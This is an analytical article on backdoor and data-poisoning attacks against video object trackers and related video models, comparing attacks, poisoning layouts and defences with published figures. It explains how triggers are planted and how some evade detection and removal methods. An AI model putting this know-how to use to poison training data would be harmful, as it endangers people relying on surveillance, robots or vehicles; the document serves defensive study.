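# Defences against backdoor attacks on video trackers

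## How a tracker is trained and how a backdoor gets into it

Visual object tracking means following one object through a video. A person or another program draws a box around the object in the first frame, and a model called the tracker predicts a box around it in every later frame. Surveillance systems, robots and self-driving cars use trackers. Unlike an image classifier, which picks one label from a fixed list, a tracker should be able to follow any object. For example, it should follow a kite even if its training videos contained no kites.

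Training a good tracker takes a lot of annotated video and computing time, so developers rely on resources made by others. *Few-Shot Backdoor Attacks on Visual Object Tracking* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) lists the usual ones as public datasets, ready-made backbone networks and other people's training platforms. Anyone who has tampered with one of these can implant a backdoor, meaning behaviour that stays hidden in the model until a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears. Backdoor attacks began with image classifiers. In 2019 Gu and colleagues published BadNets, which stamps a small visible patch on some of the training images and changes their labels. According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), the attack had a very high success rate, while the model remained accurate on ordinary images. Adapting the attack to trackers took some work because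 of how trackers operate.

### From one box to the next

Most trackers compare a template, which is a crop around the object, usually from the first frame, with a search region, which is a larger crop from the current frame. *Towards Reliable Visual Object Tracking* (Cheng, 2023), a doctoral thesis from Kyushu University, describes the most common design. A neural network called the backbone turns each crop into an array of features. A classification branch compares the two arrays and produces a score map, a grid whose cells give the tracker's confidence that the object's centre is at each location. The tracker then often lowers the scores near the edge of the grid to favour positions close to the object's previous one. It selects the cell with the highest score, and a regression branch predicts the position, width and height of the object's bounding box at that cell.

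The tracker centres each search region on the box it predicted in the previous frame, so an error in one frame shifts the search region in the next. Once the object is outside the search region, the tracker may not find it again. The template normally stays as it was in the first frame, so a fault in it affects every comparison for the rest of the video.

Li and colleagues point out that although tracking is sequential, developers break the training videos into frames and train on those. *BadTrack* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. The training program draws two frames, typically from one video, crops a template from one and a search region from the other, and centres both crops on the annotated object. It then divides the search region into many small examples and labels those that cover the object as positive and the rest as negative, meaning background. In SiamRPN++,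 a widely used tracker, each example is a candidate box, which is positive if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box is above a threshold. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the two frames come from different videos, all candidates are negative, since the template's object should not appear in the search region.

How much of this is background is easy to underestimate. For an object of width *w* and height *h*, SiamRPN++ cuts a square template with the side

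√[(*w* + (*w* + *h*)/2) × (*h* + (*w* + *h*)/2)]

and a search region with twice that side. Take an object 100 pixels wide and 60 high. The template comes out at about 159 pixels square and the search region at about 317, so the object fills roughly 6 per cent of the search region. The tracker learns what an object is largely by learning what to reject, and nobody inspects the rejected part with much care.

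Trackers differ in how they compare the template with the search region. A Siamese tracker, such as SiamFC, SiamRPN++ or SiamFC++, runs the two separately through the same backbone and then compares their features. A one-stream Transformer tracker, of which OSTrack is the standard example, cuts both crops into small square patches and processes all the patches together, so it extracts and compares features in a single step. Online-updating trackers keep learning during the video by training a small classifier on samples from frames they have already tracked, which updates their representation of the object as it turns or the light changes. DiMP is an online-updating tracker that takes in several frames at once, without splitting them into a small template and a larger search region.

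### How to read the scores

Researchers in this area often use four test collections. OTB100 has 100 videos of about 100 to 4,000 frames each. LaSOT's test set has 280 long videos, averaging around 2,500 frames. GOT-10k has over 10,000 videos, and researchers usually report results on its 180 short validation videos. VOT2018 has its own testing rules.

Precision is the share of frames in which the centre of the predicted box lies within 20 pixels of the true centre. It does not depend on the size of the box. The area under the curve (AUC) also reflects size, because it is the area under a plot of the share of frames whose IoU exceeds each overlap threshold from 0 to 1. Both measures run from 0 to 100 per cent.

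VOT2018 restarts a tracker whenever it loses the object. Its main measure, expected average overlap (EAO), combines how well the boxes fit with how often the tracker fails. The benchmark also reports accuracy, which can be misleading because it measures overlap only on successfully tracked frames. When Huang and colleagues put a backdoor into SiamRPN++, the trigger lowered accuracy only from 0.602 to 0.520, but it lowered EAO from 0.368 to 0.075. The tracker was repeatedly losing the object, but accuracy didn't reflect this because the tracker was restarted after each failure.

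A defence should raise these scores on videos that contain the trigger and leave them unchanged on videos that do not. When an attack steers the tracker towards the trigger, experimenters often measure the distance to the trigger rather than to the object, in which case high precision means the attack is working.

### What counts as a backdoor

Li and colleagues give a definition with two conditions, both on the attacked tracker's average error. This error is *E*(clean) on ordinary videos and *E*(trigger) on the same videos with the trigger added. The attack is stealthy if *E*(clean) ≤ β, for some small β, and effective if *E*(trigger) ≥ *E*(clean) + α, for some large α. The second condition doesn't require a particular wrong answer, so any sufficiently bad box counts.

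The definition does not control for occlusion. A patch stuck on an object hides part of it, and that alone may make a tracker without a backdoor do worse. Careful experiments therefore also show the trigger to a tracker trained on clean data. On OTB100, the precision of a clean SiamFC++ fell from 84.4 to 80.9 per cent when the trigger appeared in the first frame, so only a drop well beyond three or four points is evidence of a backdoor.

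Poison is training data that someone has altered to implant a backdoor. The poisoning rate is the share of training samples that have been altered, usually ten per cent in tracker experiments. Poison is clean-label if the attacker leaves the annotations correct and dirty-label if the attacker falsifies them, for instance by shifting the box off the object. In a poison-only attack, the attacker changes the data but not the training code or the model.

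Backdoors are closely related to adversarial perturbations, which are changes to the input that fool a model nobody has tampered with. The two seem best distinguished by where the weakness comes from. Tampering puts a backdoor into the model, and retraining on trustworthy data removes it. Li and colleagues instead distinguish them by the work done at test time, since an adversarial attacker runs an optimisation for each new input, while a backdoor attacker reuses the pattern already built into the model. For example, Cheng devised an adversarial attack that adds misleading motion blur, and its optimising version took about 660 milliseconds per frame and slowed SiamRPN++ from 70 frames a second to fewer than 7. However, some adversarial attacks don't need a new optimisation for each input. *A Simple and Strong Baseline for Universal Targeted Attacks* (2021) presents perturbations that an attacker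 computes once and then adds to any new video, and they still fool Siamese trackers. Retraining on trustworthy data would give no protection against these universal perturbations, because they don't depend on tampering.

*Temporal Unlearnable Examples* describes a related method, which protects the owners of private videos by adding imperceptible changes to the videos so that trackers trained on them generalise badly. The method uses no trigger, and the damage shows up on the first ordinary test, which a backdoor is designed to avoid. The result is still relevant to defence because it shows that imperceptible changes to training data can change what a tracker learns, without access to its training code.

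### Attacks that make the tracker lose its object

Li and colleagues built the first backdoor for trackers, the few-shot backdoor attack (FSBA). Their attacker controls the whole training process and then offers the finished model for download. They first adapted BadNets by flipping the labels of candidate boxes in triggered frames. This severely degraded SiamFC, which has only a classification branch, but barely affected the more complex SiamFC++, whose precision on OTB100 fell from 79.7 to 77.5 per cent with the trigger in the first frame. When they plotted the backbone's features, triggered and clean frames lay almost on top of each other. FSBA instead targets the features directly, pushing triggered frames away from clean ones in feature space during training, while ordinary training on clean frames preserves normal tracking.

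With FSBA, the precision of SiamFC++ fell from 84.0 to 25.5 per cent when the trigger appeared only in the first frame. That frame supplies the template, so one contaminated crop degrades tracking for the rest of the video. When the trigger stayed for the first tenth of the frames, precision fell to 16.3 per cent. Li and colleagues also printed the pattern, stuck it on an iPad and on a person, and filmed both with a phone. The predicted boxes shrank, and in the iPad video the tracker ended up on the wrong object. Two videos are only a demonstration, but they show that the effect can occur outside edited files.

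The backdoor also makes trackers less accurate on ordinary videos, which don't contain the trigger. SiamFC++ lost almost no accuracy, but SiamRPN++ lost a good deal. On GOT-10k, the share of frames with at least half overlap, averaged over object classes, was 78.2 per cent for the clean SiamRPN++ and 63.5 per cent for the backdoored one. A buyer who knew what score to expect would notice a drop that large.

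BadTrack, an attack that Huang and colleagues published a year later, does not require the attacker to control training. It exploits the sorting into positive and negative examples described above. The attacker puts a pattern in the background near the object and leaves the box round the object correct, so the training program labels the examples containing the pattern as background. The tracker learns to treat the pattern as background, and it rejects the object when the pattern later appears on it. With 10 per cent of frames poisoned in this way, OSTrack scored an AUC of 68.9 per cent on ordinary LaSOT videos and 17.5 per cent on triggered ones.

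There is also a dirty-label version, in which the pattern is on the object and the attacker moves the box away from the object. The table compares both versions with FSBA, and its third column shows the control described earlier.

| Attack | Tracker, test set and measure | Clean-trained tracker, trigger shown | Backdoored tracker, no trigger | Backdoored tracker, trigger shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
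| FSBA, first frame only (Li and colleagues) | SiamFC++, OTB100, precision | 80.9 | 84.0 | 25.5 |
| FSBA, first frame only | SiamRPN++, OTB100, precision | 82.8 | 78.9 | 19.8 |
| BadTrack, clean-label (Huang and colleagues) | SiamRPN++, LaSOT, AUC | 44.8 | 49.3 | 19.5 |
| BadTrack, dirty-label | SiamRPN++, LaSOT, AUC | 44.8 | 46.9 | 7.2 |
| BadTrack, clean-label | OSTrack, LaSOT, AUC | 67.5 | 68.9 | 17.5 |
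| BadTrack, dirty-label | OSTrack, LaSOT, AUC | 67.5 | 68.1 | 67.8 |

In the last two rows, falsified boxes severely degrade SiamRPN++ but have no effect on OSTrack, while the clean-label poison works on both. Huang and colleagues attribute OSTrack's resistance to falsified boxes to its Transformer, which learns from the patches of the whole search region at once, so wrong labels disturb it less. A dataset owner who only checks the annotations therefore guards against falsified boxes but misses the clean-label poison, which is the attack that works on OSTrack, the stronger tracker.

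Huang and colleagues also argue that the clean-label poison would survive a manual check of the dataset, because reviewers look at the bounding box, which is correct. They did not test this on reviewers. Their default trigger is a clearly visible chessboard pattern, and they state that hiding it was not their aim, so anyone who looked at the backgrounds of a few dozen frames would have a fair chance of spotting it. Their argument is more convincing for reviewers who check data the way people do now than for reviewers who know what to look for.

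BadTrack and FSBA also differ in how long the trigger must stay visible. In the BadTrack tests, the first frame is clean and the trigger appears on the object in every later frame. Once the trigger disappears, the tracker usually finds the object again if it is still inside the search region. A trigger in every second frame does much less harm than one in every frame. A monitor would therefore have many frames in which to detect BadTrack, whereas the decisive frame in an FSBA attack may be the first.

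The symptoms also vary. Under FSBA, the box sometimes jumps to another object, sometimes grows or shrinks, and occasionally drifts back onto the target when the target crosses its path. Under BadTrack, OSTrack tends to move to a similar object nearby if there is one, or to follow only the half of the target that the pattern leaves uncovered. Against a very plain background, such as an empty sky, it may keep tracking correctly because the target with the pattern on it still resembles the template more than the background does.

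### Attacks that choose where the tracker goes

FSBA and BadTrack are untargeted attacks, in which the attacker wants the tracker to lose the object, no matter where the box ends up. *TAT* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a targeted attack that makes the tracker follow the trigger. The attacker again controls training. The trigger must appear in both the template and the search region, so that the tracker matches one copy with the other and abandons the real object.

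For SiamRPN++ on OTB100, Cheng reports that the predicted box landed within 20 pixels of the trigger in 97.8 per cent of frames, compared with 15.4 per cent for a clean-trained tracker. On ordinary videos the backdoored tracker's precision was 85.2 per cent, half a point below normal. With the trigger in the template alone, it still followed the real object at 81.6 per cent, so a tracker tested by adding a suspicious pattern only to the first frame would seem nearly normal. The edge penalty on the score map strengthens the attack, because after the box has jumped to the trigger, the next search region is centred on the trigger and the true object sits near the edge, where its scores count for less.

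According to Huang and colleagues, TAT was tested only on Siamese trackers, but the thesis also tests it on STARK, a Transformer tracker, which followed the trigger in 99.8 per cent of frames on OTB100. Cheng and colleagues also designed a second version of TAT to evade two known defences, so testing a defence against the basic version alone gives little evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who has read the defence literature.

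Until 2025, attackers needed control of training to steer a tracker; by altering the data alone, they could only make it lose its object. Two papers have since described attacks that steer the tracker through the data alone. *Poison-Only and Targeted Backdoor Attack Against Visual Object Tracking* (Gu, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that alters only training data and can make the predicted box grow or shrink, follow a false path, or both. It also compares poisoning single frames scattered over many videos with poisoning every frame of chosen videos. *TSBA* (Zhang, Pu and colleagues, March 2026) describes a two-stage attack that places triggers on the object and on a selected part of the background, and optimises them to be both effective and hard to notice. Zhang, Pu and colleagues report that the attack degrades Siamese trackers, Transformer trackers and trackers that use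 temporal information, and that it outperforms earlier attacks.

In 2023, Huang and colleagues speculated that trackers that use several frames, especially those that keep learning during the video, would resist backdoors better. DiMP did hold up well against BadTrack, but BadTrack relies on a fixed division into template and search region, which DiMP lacks. If the TSBA result stands, part of DiMP's resistance came from this mismatch rather than from its use of temporal information.

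The newest work attacks trackers that follow many objects at once. Zhang and Lang (2026), in *Towards invisible backdoor attacks on multi-object tracking via suppressed feature learning*, poison a small portion of the training data so that objects bearing a trigger escape tracking. The triggers differ from sample to sample, so a defender can't find them by searching the data for one repeated picture.

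### Where a defender can act

A defender can intervene at four points: the data, the training, the finished model and the running tracker. The choice depends mostly on what the defender has access to.

Inspecting the data requires having the videos and their annotations before training starts, as a laboratory that downloads public collections does. There are many such collections. Huang and colleagues trained SiamRPN++ on four and OSTrack on four, with only one in common. They note that researchers often fetch these files from mirrors or third parties when the official site is slow or restricted, and they advise using official sources and trying to reproduce published scores. Using official sources is sound advice. Trying to reproduce the scores would catch careless attacks such as FSBA on SiamRPN++, but it would have reassured a victim of their own attack on OSTrack, because the backdoored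 tracker scored 68.9 per cent on LaSOT against 68.1 for the clean one.

To act during training, a defender must control the data and the training code and have the computing power to run it. The defender can then change how the program draws frames, mix or blend examples, or give less weight to samples that look odd. Someone who downloads a finished tracker can do none of this, and with FSBA and TAT the attacker runs the training. For that reason, Li and colleagues left defences of this type out of their tests.

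Defending a finished model requires its weights and usually some videos known to be clean. A defender can check whether the model has a backdoor, for example by trigger reverse-engineering, which uses optimisation to search for a pattern that makes the tracker fail. A defender can also repair the model by fine-tuning it on clean videos or pruning suspicious parts of the network. A company that rents a tracker as an online service does not have the weights, so it can only send in videos and look at the boxes that come back.

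The last chance to stop a backdoor is while the tracker is running. A defence at this stage needs only the incoming video, the tracker's outputs and a way to raise an alarm or switch to another system, which is less than a defence needs at any earlier stage. The defender has only a few hundredths of a second before the next frame arrives, and does not know where the object really is. Any cleaning of the frames must also leave positions intact. A classifier will tolerate a flipped or shifted picture, but as Li and colleagues observe, a tracker outputs a position, so moving the object changes the output.

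### Why defences for classifiers often do not fit

Most backdoor defences were written for image classifiers. A typical backdoored classifier has a target class, which is the wrong label, say "speed limit", that the trigger produces whatever the picture shows. Many of these defences depend on that regularity because it gives the defender something to search for.

In trigger reverse-engineering, the defender usually takes each class in turn and searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign all other pictures to it. This pattern has to be large for a class the attacker hasn't targeted, so if one class out of forty needs only a tiny patch, that class is probably the target. Some data inspection methods also rely on the attack having a target class. They collect all training pictures with one label and look for a second cluster among them, since poisoned pictures resemble each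 other more than they resemble the class's genuine pictures. One run-time test blends the incoming picture with unrelated ones, on the reasoning that the predicted label will vary if the picture is clean but stay the same if it contains the trigger.

A tracker has no list of classes to go through, only positive and negative examples, which are defined relative to the template. The same picture of a dog is the object in one training pair and background in the next. Everything labelled "background" therefore amounts to almost the whole dataset, with no natural group from which poisoned examples could stand out. This independence from object categories hinders the defences as much as the attacks. Huang and colleagues name it as one reason why attacks on classifiers do not transfer to trackers.

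BadTrack formally has a target class, the background, but the method still doesn't work against it. Background is the correct answer for most candidates in most frames, so a pattern that produces that answer is not suspicious. Nearly any picture pasted over an object will make a clean tracker lose it if the picture is big enough; Huang and colleagues saw their clean tracker get worse as the patch grew. With only two classes, there are also no forty others from which to estimate a normal pattern size. The defender would have to know how small a patch must be for its effect to be suspicious, and that depends on the tracker, the object and the scene.

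Targeted attacks again produce a regularity, but it lies in the output's relation to the trigger or to the previous box, which stays constant even though the output differs in every frame. Under TAT the box goes wherever the trigger is, and under the attack of Gu and colleagues it takes on a chosen size or drifts in a chosen direction. A defence can test for this regularity, but it has to work with score maps and sequences of boxes. Cheng shows how to adapt the blending test by mixing an unrelated search region into the current one and checking whether the score map, rather than a label, stays the same.

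The only defences that carry over unchanged from classifiers to trackers are those that don't depend on class labels, such as altering the colours of each frame, fine-tuning on clean videos, and pruning. Li and colleagues and Huang and colleagues tested their attacks mainly against defences of this kind, so the early work on trackers provides a good deal of evidence about a few generic defences and very little about the more thorough methods available for classifiers.

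## How poison can be spread over frames and videos

After choosing a trigger, an attacker must decide which training frames will carry it and how long to show it to the finished tracker. These decisions are easy to confuse because people use words like "few-shot" and "temporal" for both. FSBA, for example, can work with a trigger that appears in a single frame of the test video, but we can't infer from this how many training frames the attacker altered. The first decision matters to someone inspecting a dataset, and the second to someone monitoring a running tracker.

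### Three ways to lay out poison

In random-frame poisoning, the attacker alters single frames scattered over many videos and leaves the surrounding frames unchanged. In BadTrack, Huang and colleagues did this to a tenth of all training frames, chosen at random. In whole-video poisoning, the attacker alters every frame in some videos and leaves the other videos clean. With either layout, each altered frame normally contains the complete trigger.

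In a temporally spread trigger, the attacker divides the signal over many frames, so that each frame carries little of it. The attacker usually has to alter an entire clip to do this, so a list of the altered files would look the same as for whole-video poisoning.

Pasting a logo into the corner of every frame of a video is whole-video poisoning if an attacker does it to implant a backdoor, but the trigger isn't temporally spread, because each frame contains the whole logo. A broadcaster's own logo is not poison, because nobody added it to implant a backdoor, although a tracker might still learn an accidental association with it.

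A flash that lasts one frame is harder to classify. Its entire signal is in that frame rather than spread over several, so it is not a temporal trigger, even though viewers notice it by comparing the frame with those before and after. If the attacker scatters such flashes over many videos, this is random-frame poisoning. The flash also shows that a complete trigger is not always obvious, since the bright frame could pass for an overexposed photograph if seen outside its video.

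Some attacks fall between these layouts. *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) attacks a model that forecasts road scenes. In one example, it alters only four consecutive frames of a 39-frame scene.

The layouts also require different access to the data. If an attacker poisons 10 per cent of frames at random, a 100-frame video has about a 3 in 100,000 chance of containing no poisoned frames. The attacker must therefore be able to edit nearly every video in the collection, as the operator of an unofficial mirror could. Someone who contributes only some of the videos can poison only those, so whole-video poisoning is the natural choice.

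### What ends up in a training pair

The layout affects training because the training program draws frames in pairs. The illustrative calculation below, which does not come from any of the papers, assumes that the attacker poisons 10 per cent of the data and that both frames of a pair come from the same video.

| Where the trigger is | Random frames poisoned | Whole videos poisoned |
|---|---|---|
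| Both frames | 1% of pairs | 10% of pairs |
| Template frame only | 9% | 0% |
| Search frame only | 9% | 0% |
| Neither frame | 81% | 90% |

If an attacker poisons a fraction *p* of frames at random, the trigger appears in both frames of a fraction *p*² of pairs and in exactly one frame of a fraction 2*p*(1 − *p*). If the attacker instead poisons a fraction *p* of whole videos, the trigger appears in both frames of a fraction *p* of pairs, and no pair has it in only one. Random frames therefore give 2(1 − *p*)/*p* pairs with one triggered frame for every pair with two, which is 18 at a poisoning rate of 10 per cent and 38 at 5 per cent.

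SiamRPN++ also trains on pairs of frames from two different videos. For these pairs, the two layouts give the same figures, because one video's poisoning is independent of another's. If one pair in five were of this kind, whole-video poisoning would put the trigger in both frames of 8.2 per cent of pairs and in exactly one frame of 3.6 per cent. The difference from random frames would be smaller but still large.

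The layout should hardly affect some attacks, such as the clean-label version of BadTrack. That version needs the pattern only in the search region, in the background outside the template crop, and the chance that a given search region comes from a poisoned frame is 10 per cent in both columns of the table. Huang and colleagues used random frames throughout, so their experiments don't test this prediction.

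The targeted attack of Gu and colleagues is more sensitive to pairing, at least in its clean-label version, where the attacker puts the pattern on the real object and leaves the box correct so that the tracker learns the pattern as part of the object's appearance. When both frames of a pair contain the pattern, the tracker can find the object by matching one copy with the other. When only one frame contains it, the right answer is still the object, so the tracker learns to ignore the pattern. Poisoning 10 per cent of frames at random produces 18 pairs that hinder the attack for every one that helps it, while poisoning whole videos produces only pairs that help it.

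In the dirty-label version, the attacker moves the box onto the pattern. Training on a pair with a clean template and a poisoned search region then teaches the tracker to follow the pattern whatever the template contains, so mixed pairs help the attack in this version. If this reasoning is right, the choice between random frames and whole videos should affect clean-label poison a lot and dirty-label poison only a little.

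### The comparison on real trackers

Gu and colleagues tested both layouts on SiamFC++ and SiamRPN++, each with correct and with falsified boxes. For attacks on box size, they used target values from 0.90 to 1.10 and reported a size score, where lower values evidently mean smaller boxes. For attacks on the path, they reported a slope, which is higher when the box drifts away faster. The table gives results for the strongest settings and for an unattacked ("benign") model.

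| Attack, tracker and test set | Benign model | Dirty-label, random frames | Dirty-label, whole videos | Clean-label, random frames | Clean-label, whole videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink, SiamFC++, GOT-10k | 1.051 | 0.743 | 0.732 | 1.002 | 0.728 |
| Shrink, SiamRPN++, GOT-10k | 0.979 | 0.725 | 0.734 | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Shrink, SiamRPN++, OTB100 | 0.994 | 0.864 | 0.863 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Enlarge, SiamFC++, GOT-10k | 1.071 | 1.544 | 1.781 | 1.351 | 1.733 |
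| Drift, SiamFC++, GOT-10k | 0.059 | 0.276 | 0.291 | 0.150 | 0.291 |
| Drift, SiamFC++, OTB100 | 0.032 | 0.318 | 0.324 | 0.153 | 0.326 |
| Drift, SiamRPN++, OTB100 | 0.032 | 0.260 | 0.288 | 0.048 | 0.216 |

The first row, with correct boxes, fits the prediction well. Poisoning random frames barely shrinks the box (1.002, against 1.051 for the benign model), while poisoning whole videos lowers the score to 0.728. With falsified boxes, the two layouts score almost the same, at 0.743 and 0.732.

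The other rows show a gap in the same direction, but its size varies a lot. On SiamFC++, clean-label random frames achieve about 15 per cent of the shrinkage that whole videos achieve. On SiamRPN++ and the same test set, they achieve about 45 per cent, which is a substantial share. When the aim is to make the box drift on SiamRPN++ and OTB100, they achieve almost nothing. Dirty-label poison also depends somewhat on layout, since whole videos enlarge the box noticeably more than random frames do. When the attacker only wants the box to stay where it is, every combination works. For SiamFC++ on GOT-10k, the slope falls from 0.036 to between 0.004 and 0.008. The pairing argument explains the direction of the main difference, but not why two Siamese trackers differ so much.

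The published tables contain some apparent errors. One dirty-label shrinking result for SiamFC++ on OTB100 is listed as 1.736, but the neighbouring values suggest 0.736. One score for the benign SiamRPN++ is listed as 0.120, where 1.120 would fit. The drift results for SiamRPN++ on GOT-10k are identical to the third decimal for random frames and whole videos in all ten cells, which is very unlikely for separately trained models. Two of the enlargement scores for SiamFC++ on OTB100 also appear in two different rows. The table above omits all of these results, and the contrast for clean-label poison doesn't depend on them, but an independent replication would be welcome.

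The result gives attackers a good reason to poison whole videos if they want to steer the tracker and keep the annotations correct. A defender then has no clean frames from the same video to compare with the poisoned ones.

### A trigger divided over time

In *Temporal-Distributed Backdoor Attack Against Video Based Action Recognition*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied models that classify the action in a short clip. Earlier attacks on such models stamped the same image trigger on every frame, so each frame contained a complete trigger that image defences could detect. Li, Wang and colleagues instead divided the trigger across the clip.

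They use a Fourier transform, which rewrites the clip as a sum of wave patterns. Each wave varies across the width and height of the picture and also over time. If *v* is the clip, *b*ₙ are the waves and *r*ₙ is the amount of each wave, then

*v* = Σ *r*ₙ *b*ₙ.

The attacker adds a fixed amount δ to a chosen set *I* of these coefficients and converts the result back into a video:

*v*′ = Π(*v* + δ Σ *b*ₙ), with the sum taken over the waves in *I*.

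The operator Π forces every pixel back to a permitted brightness value. Each wave runs through the whole clip, so changing one coefficient changes every frame slightly. The change differs from frame to frame because the wave rises and falls over time. The fifth and twentieth frames, for example, contain different faint residues, and neither alone is the trigger.

Each frame therefore looks clean. Li, Wang and colleagues compared altered and original frames in small windows and reported the similarity score of the worst window, where 1 means identical. Their attack scored 0.972, while a white BadNets patch scored 0.173. FTtrojan, an older attack that also works with frequencies, scored 0.982, so its changes are even fainter. It is a useful comparison because its trigger is faint but not spread over time. It treats each frame separately and puts the whole trigger in each one.

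The attack made four convolutional models assign the attacker's chosen label to between 85 and 100 per cent of triggered clips across three datasets. For SlowFast, a common action-recognition model, the rate was 97.9 per cent on UCF-101, a collection of 13,320 clips in 101 classes, while accuracy on ordinary clips fell from 84.5 to 81.0 per cent. A Transformer-based model was about as vulnerable. However, these were dirty-label attacks, and the attacker altered a fifth of the training clips, which is a large share. With 1 per cent altered, only one of the four convolutional models learned the backdoor well.

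Li, Wang and colleagues argue that the faint patterns in consecutive frames activate the backdoor only in combination. One of their experiments suggests that the combination need not be complete. They embedded the trigger in 32-frame clips, then reduced the clips to 16 frames before training, as a developer might to save computing time. The attack still succeeded on 96.4 per cent of triggered clips, so discarding half the frames does not prevent it.

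The defences tested on the SlowFast model also included Neural Cleanse, PT-RED and TABOR, which reverse-engineer the trigger. They calculate how far the pattern recovered for the attacker's class stands out from those recovered for the other classes, and an index above 2 counts as detection. STRIP tests inputs at run time by blending them, and activation clustering inspects the data for a second cluster under one label.

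The remaining methods are meant to prevent or remove the backdoor. DBD trains the network's feature extractor without the labels, which may be false. Neural attention distillation retrains the model to imitate a cleaner copy of itself. Fine-pruning removes neurons that seem to belong to the backdoor. Unlearning fine-tunes the model on clean clips that have a recovered trigger added but keep their correct labels.

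| Defence | What the figure measures | Temporally spread trigger | BadNets patch in every frame | FTtrojan in every frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Index, above 2 is a detection | 0.1 | 134.1 | 3.4 |
| PT-RED | Index, above 2 is a detection | 1.6 | 13.5 | 2.7 |
| TABOR | Index, above 2 is a detection | 0.2 | 7.2 | 1.9 |
| STRIP | Triggered clips caught | 25.7% | 93.5% | 24.9% |
| Activation clustering | Poisoned training clips caught | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
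| None | Attack success | 97.9% | 98.6% | 83.4% |
| DBD | Attack success | 97.3% | 99.7% | 68.7% |
| Neural attention distillation | Attack success | 86.1% | 98.3% | 1.2% |
| Fine-pruning | Attack success | 86.8% | 61.7% | 8.0% |
| Unlearning | Attack success | 97.9% | 49.3% | 0.7% |

No defence in the table dealt with the temporally spread trigger, but several failed for reasons other than the spreading. Activation clustering missed even the white patch, so it was not working on this model. DBD didn't stop the patch either, and Li, Wang and colleagues had simplified it to save computation. STRIP, which they set to raise a false alarm on 15 per cent of clean clips, caught the conspicuous triggers but missed the faint ones, including FTtrojan, so it appears to fail because a trigger is faint.

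The comparison with FTtrojan gives better evidence about the effect of spreading a trigger over time. Neural Cleanse and PT-RED detected FTtrojan but missed the temporally spread trigger. Li, Wang and colleagues write that TABOR also detected FTtrojan, but TABOR's index for it, 1.9, is below their own threshold. Distillation, fine-pruning and unlearning almost eliminated FTtrojan but had little effect on the temporally spread trigger. Unlearning's failure was to be expected, because it relied on the pattern that PT-RED had recovered, which was the wrong one.

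Even this comparison has weaknesses. FTtrojan's backdoor was weaker to begin with, and a weak backdoor may be easier to remove. The search methods were so slow on video that Li, Wang and colleagues applied them to only ten of the 101 classes, including the attacker's. The index therefore compares the attacker's class with nine others, a small sample for judging what is normal.

A defender could in principle search for the trigger among the Fourier coefficients instead of the pixels. Li, Wang and colleagues consider this impractical because the defender wouldn't know which frequencies the attacker had changed. UNICORN, a method that also searches for the space in which the trigger lies, needed too much computation for them to run on video. However, the backdoored models also responded to changes at frequencies the attacker had never used, especially lower ones, so a search might succeed without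 finding the exact frequencies the attacker changed. They call this collateral damage and suspect it comes from clipping the pixel values, which leaves small traces at all frequencies. They expect collateral damage to affect how well the attack evades defences, but leave the question open.

A trigger spread over time would probably not work on most trackers. SlowFast can combine such a signal across frames because it receives 32 frames together and has filters that extend over time. A Siamese tracker or OSTrack receives only a template and one search region, so it would get two faint fragments of the signal and could not add up the rest. The tracker also crops and rescales each frame around a moving object, which would shift and stretch the waves differently every time. FSBA, BadTrack and TAT all use a trigger that is complete in a single frame.

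Trackers that carry information across many frames are the more plausible target. Zhang and colleagues' TSBA attack reportedly works on them, but its triggers are patterns placed in parts of the picture, so the result doesn't show whether a signal divided over time would work. The defence results from action recognition are best read as a warning about those trackers.

### How long the trigger must stay visible

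FSBA and BadTrack seem to differ in how long the trigger must appear at test time. Li and colleagues found that one or a few frames can be enough for FSBA, while BadTrack requires the trigger to stay on the object.

The template accounts for much of the difference between FSBA and BadTrack. An FSBA trigger in the first frame contaminates the template, which the tracker uses in every later comparison. BadTrack's pattern appears only in search regions. The tracker uses each search region once, so the pattern stops affecting it after that frame unless the box has already moved too far from the object to recover.

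Huang and colleagues tested triggers that appear in only some frames, using OSTrack on the LaSOT videos. They first put the trigger in the first 100 to 1,000 frames after the template. The damage grew with the number of frames, but even 1,000 frames did much less harm than a trigger in every frame. They then spaced the trigger at regular intervals, from one frame in ten to one in two. The damage grew steadily as the intervals shortened, but again stayed well below that of a trigger in every frame.

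They conclude that the damage is proportional to the number of triggered frames, wherever they occur in the video. Under that rule, a trigger in half the frames would give an AUC of about 43 per cent, midway between 68.9 per cent without the trigger and 17.5 per cent with it in every frame. The rule describes averages over a whole test set. In a single video, a few triggered frames could still make tracking fail, for example if the box jumps to a similar object and follows it away from the real one.

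BadDreamer tests partial exposure in a different kind of system. A world model takes four frames from a car's front camera and predicts the next four, and a second model plans the car's path using the first model's internal representation of that future. The attacker adds an oncoming delivery rider in yellow to the first four frames of some training clips but leaves the next four unchanged, so the world model learns to predict that this rider will vanish. Each of the first four frames shows the whole rider, so the trigger is not spread over time in the sense used above, although Shuai and colleagues call the attack spatio-temporal.

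When Shuai and colleagues poisoned 5 per cent of the clips, the rider disappeared from the forecast in 92.5 per cent of tests where he was visible in all four input frames. The rate was 78.4 per cent when they also included clips that showed him in only some of the frames. They take the difference as evidence that the backdoor responds to a trigger that persists over several frames.

The gap shrinks when the clean model's failure rates are subtracted. Without any backdoor, the world model dropped the rider from its forecast in 18.8 per cent of full-exposure tests and 11.3 per cent of the looser ones. Subtracting these rates leaves 73.7 and 67.1 points, a difference of under 7. With 2.5 per cent of clips poisoned, the same subtraction leaves 67.4 and 66.3 points, almost no difference. Persistence seems to matter more for the complete chain, in which the rider disappears and the planned path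 also continues forward when the car should yield. After subtraction, the difference for the complete chain is about 15 points at the higher poisoning rate but only 2 at the lower one.

The looser test mixes clips with different amounts of exposure, so it doesn't give separate success rates for one frame and two. It shows that the rider often disappears from the forecast even when visible in fewer than four of the four input frames, so a monitor that flags a suspicious object only if it appears in every frame would miss many of these attacks.

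## Why checking single frames can miss poison

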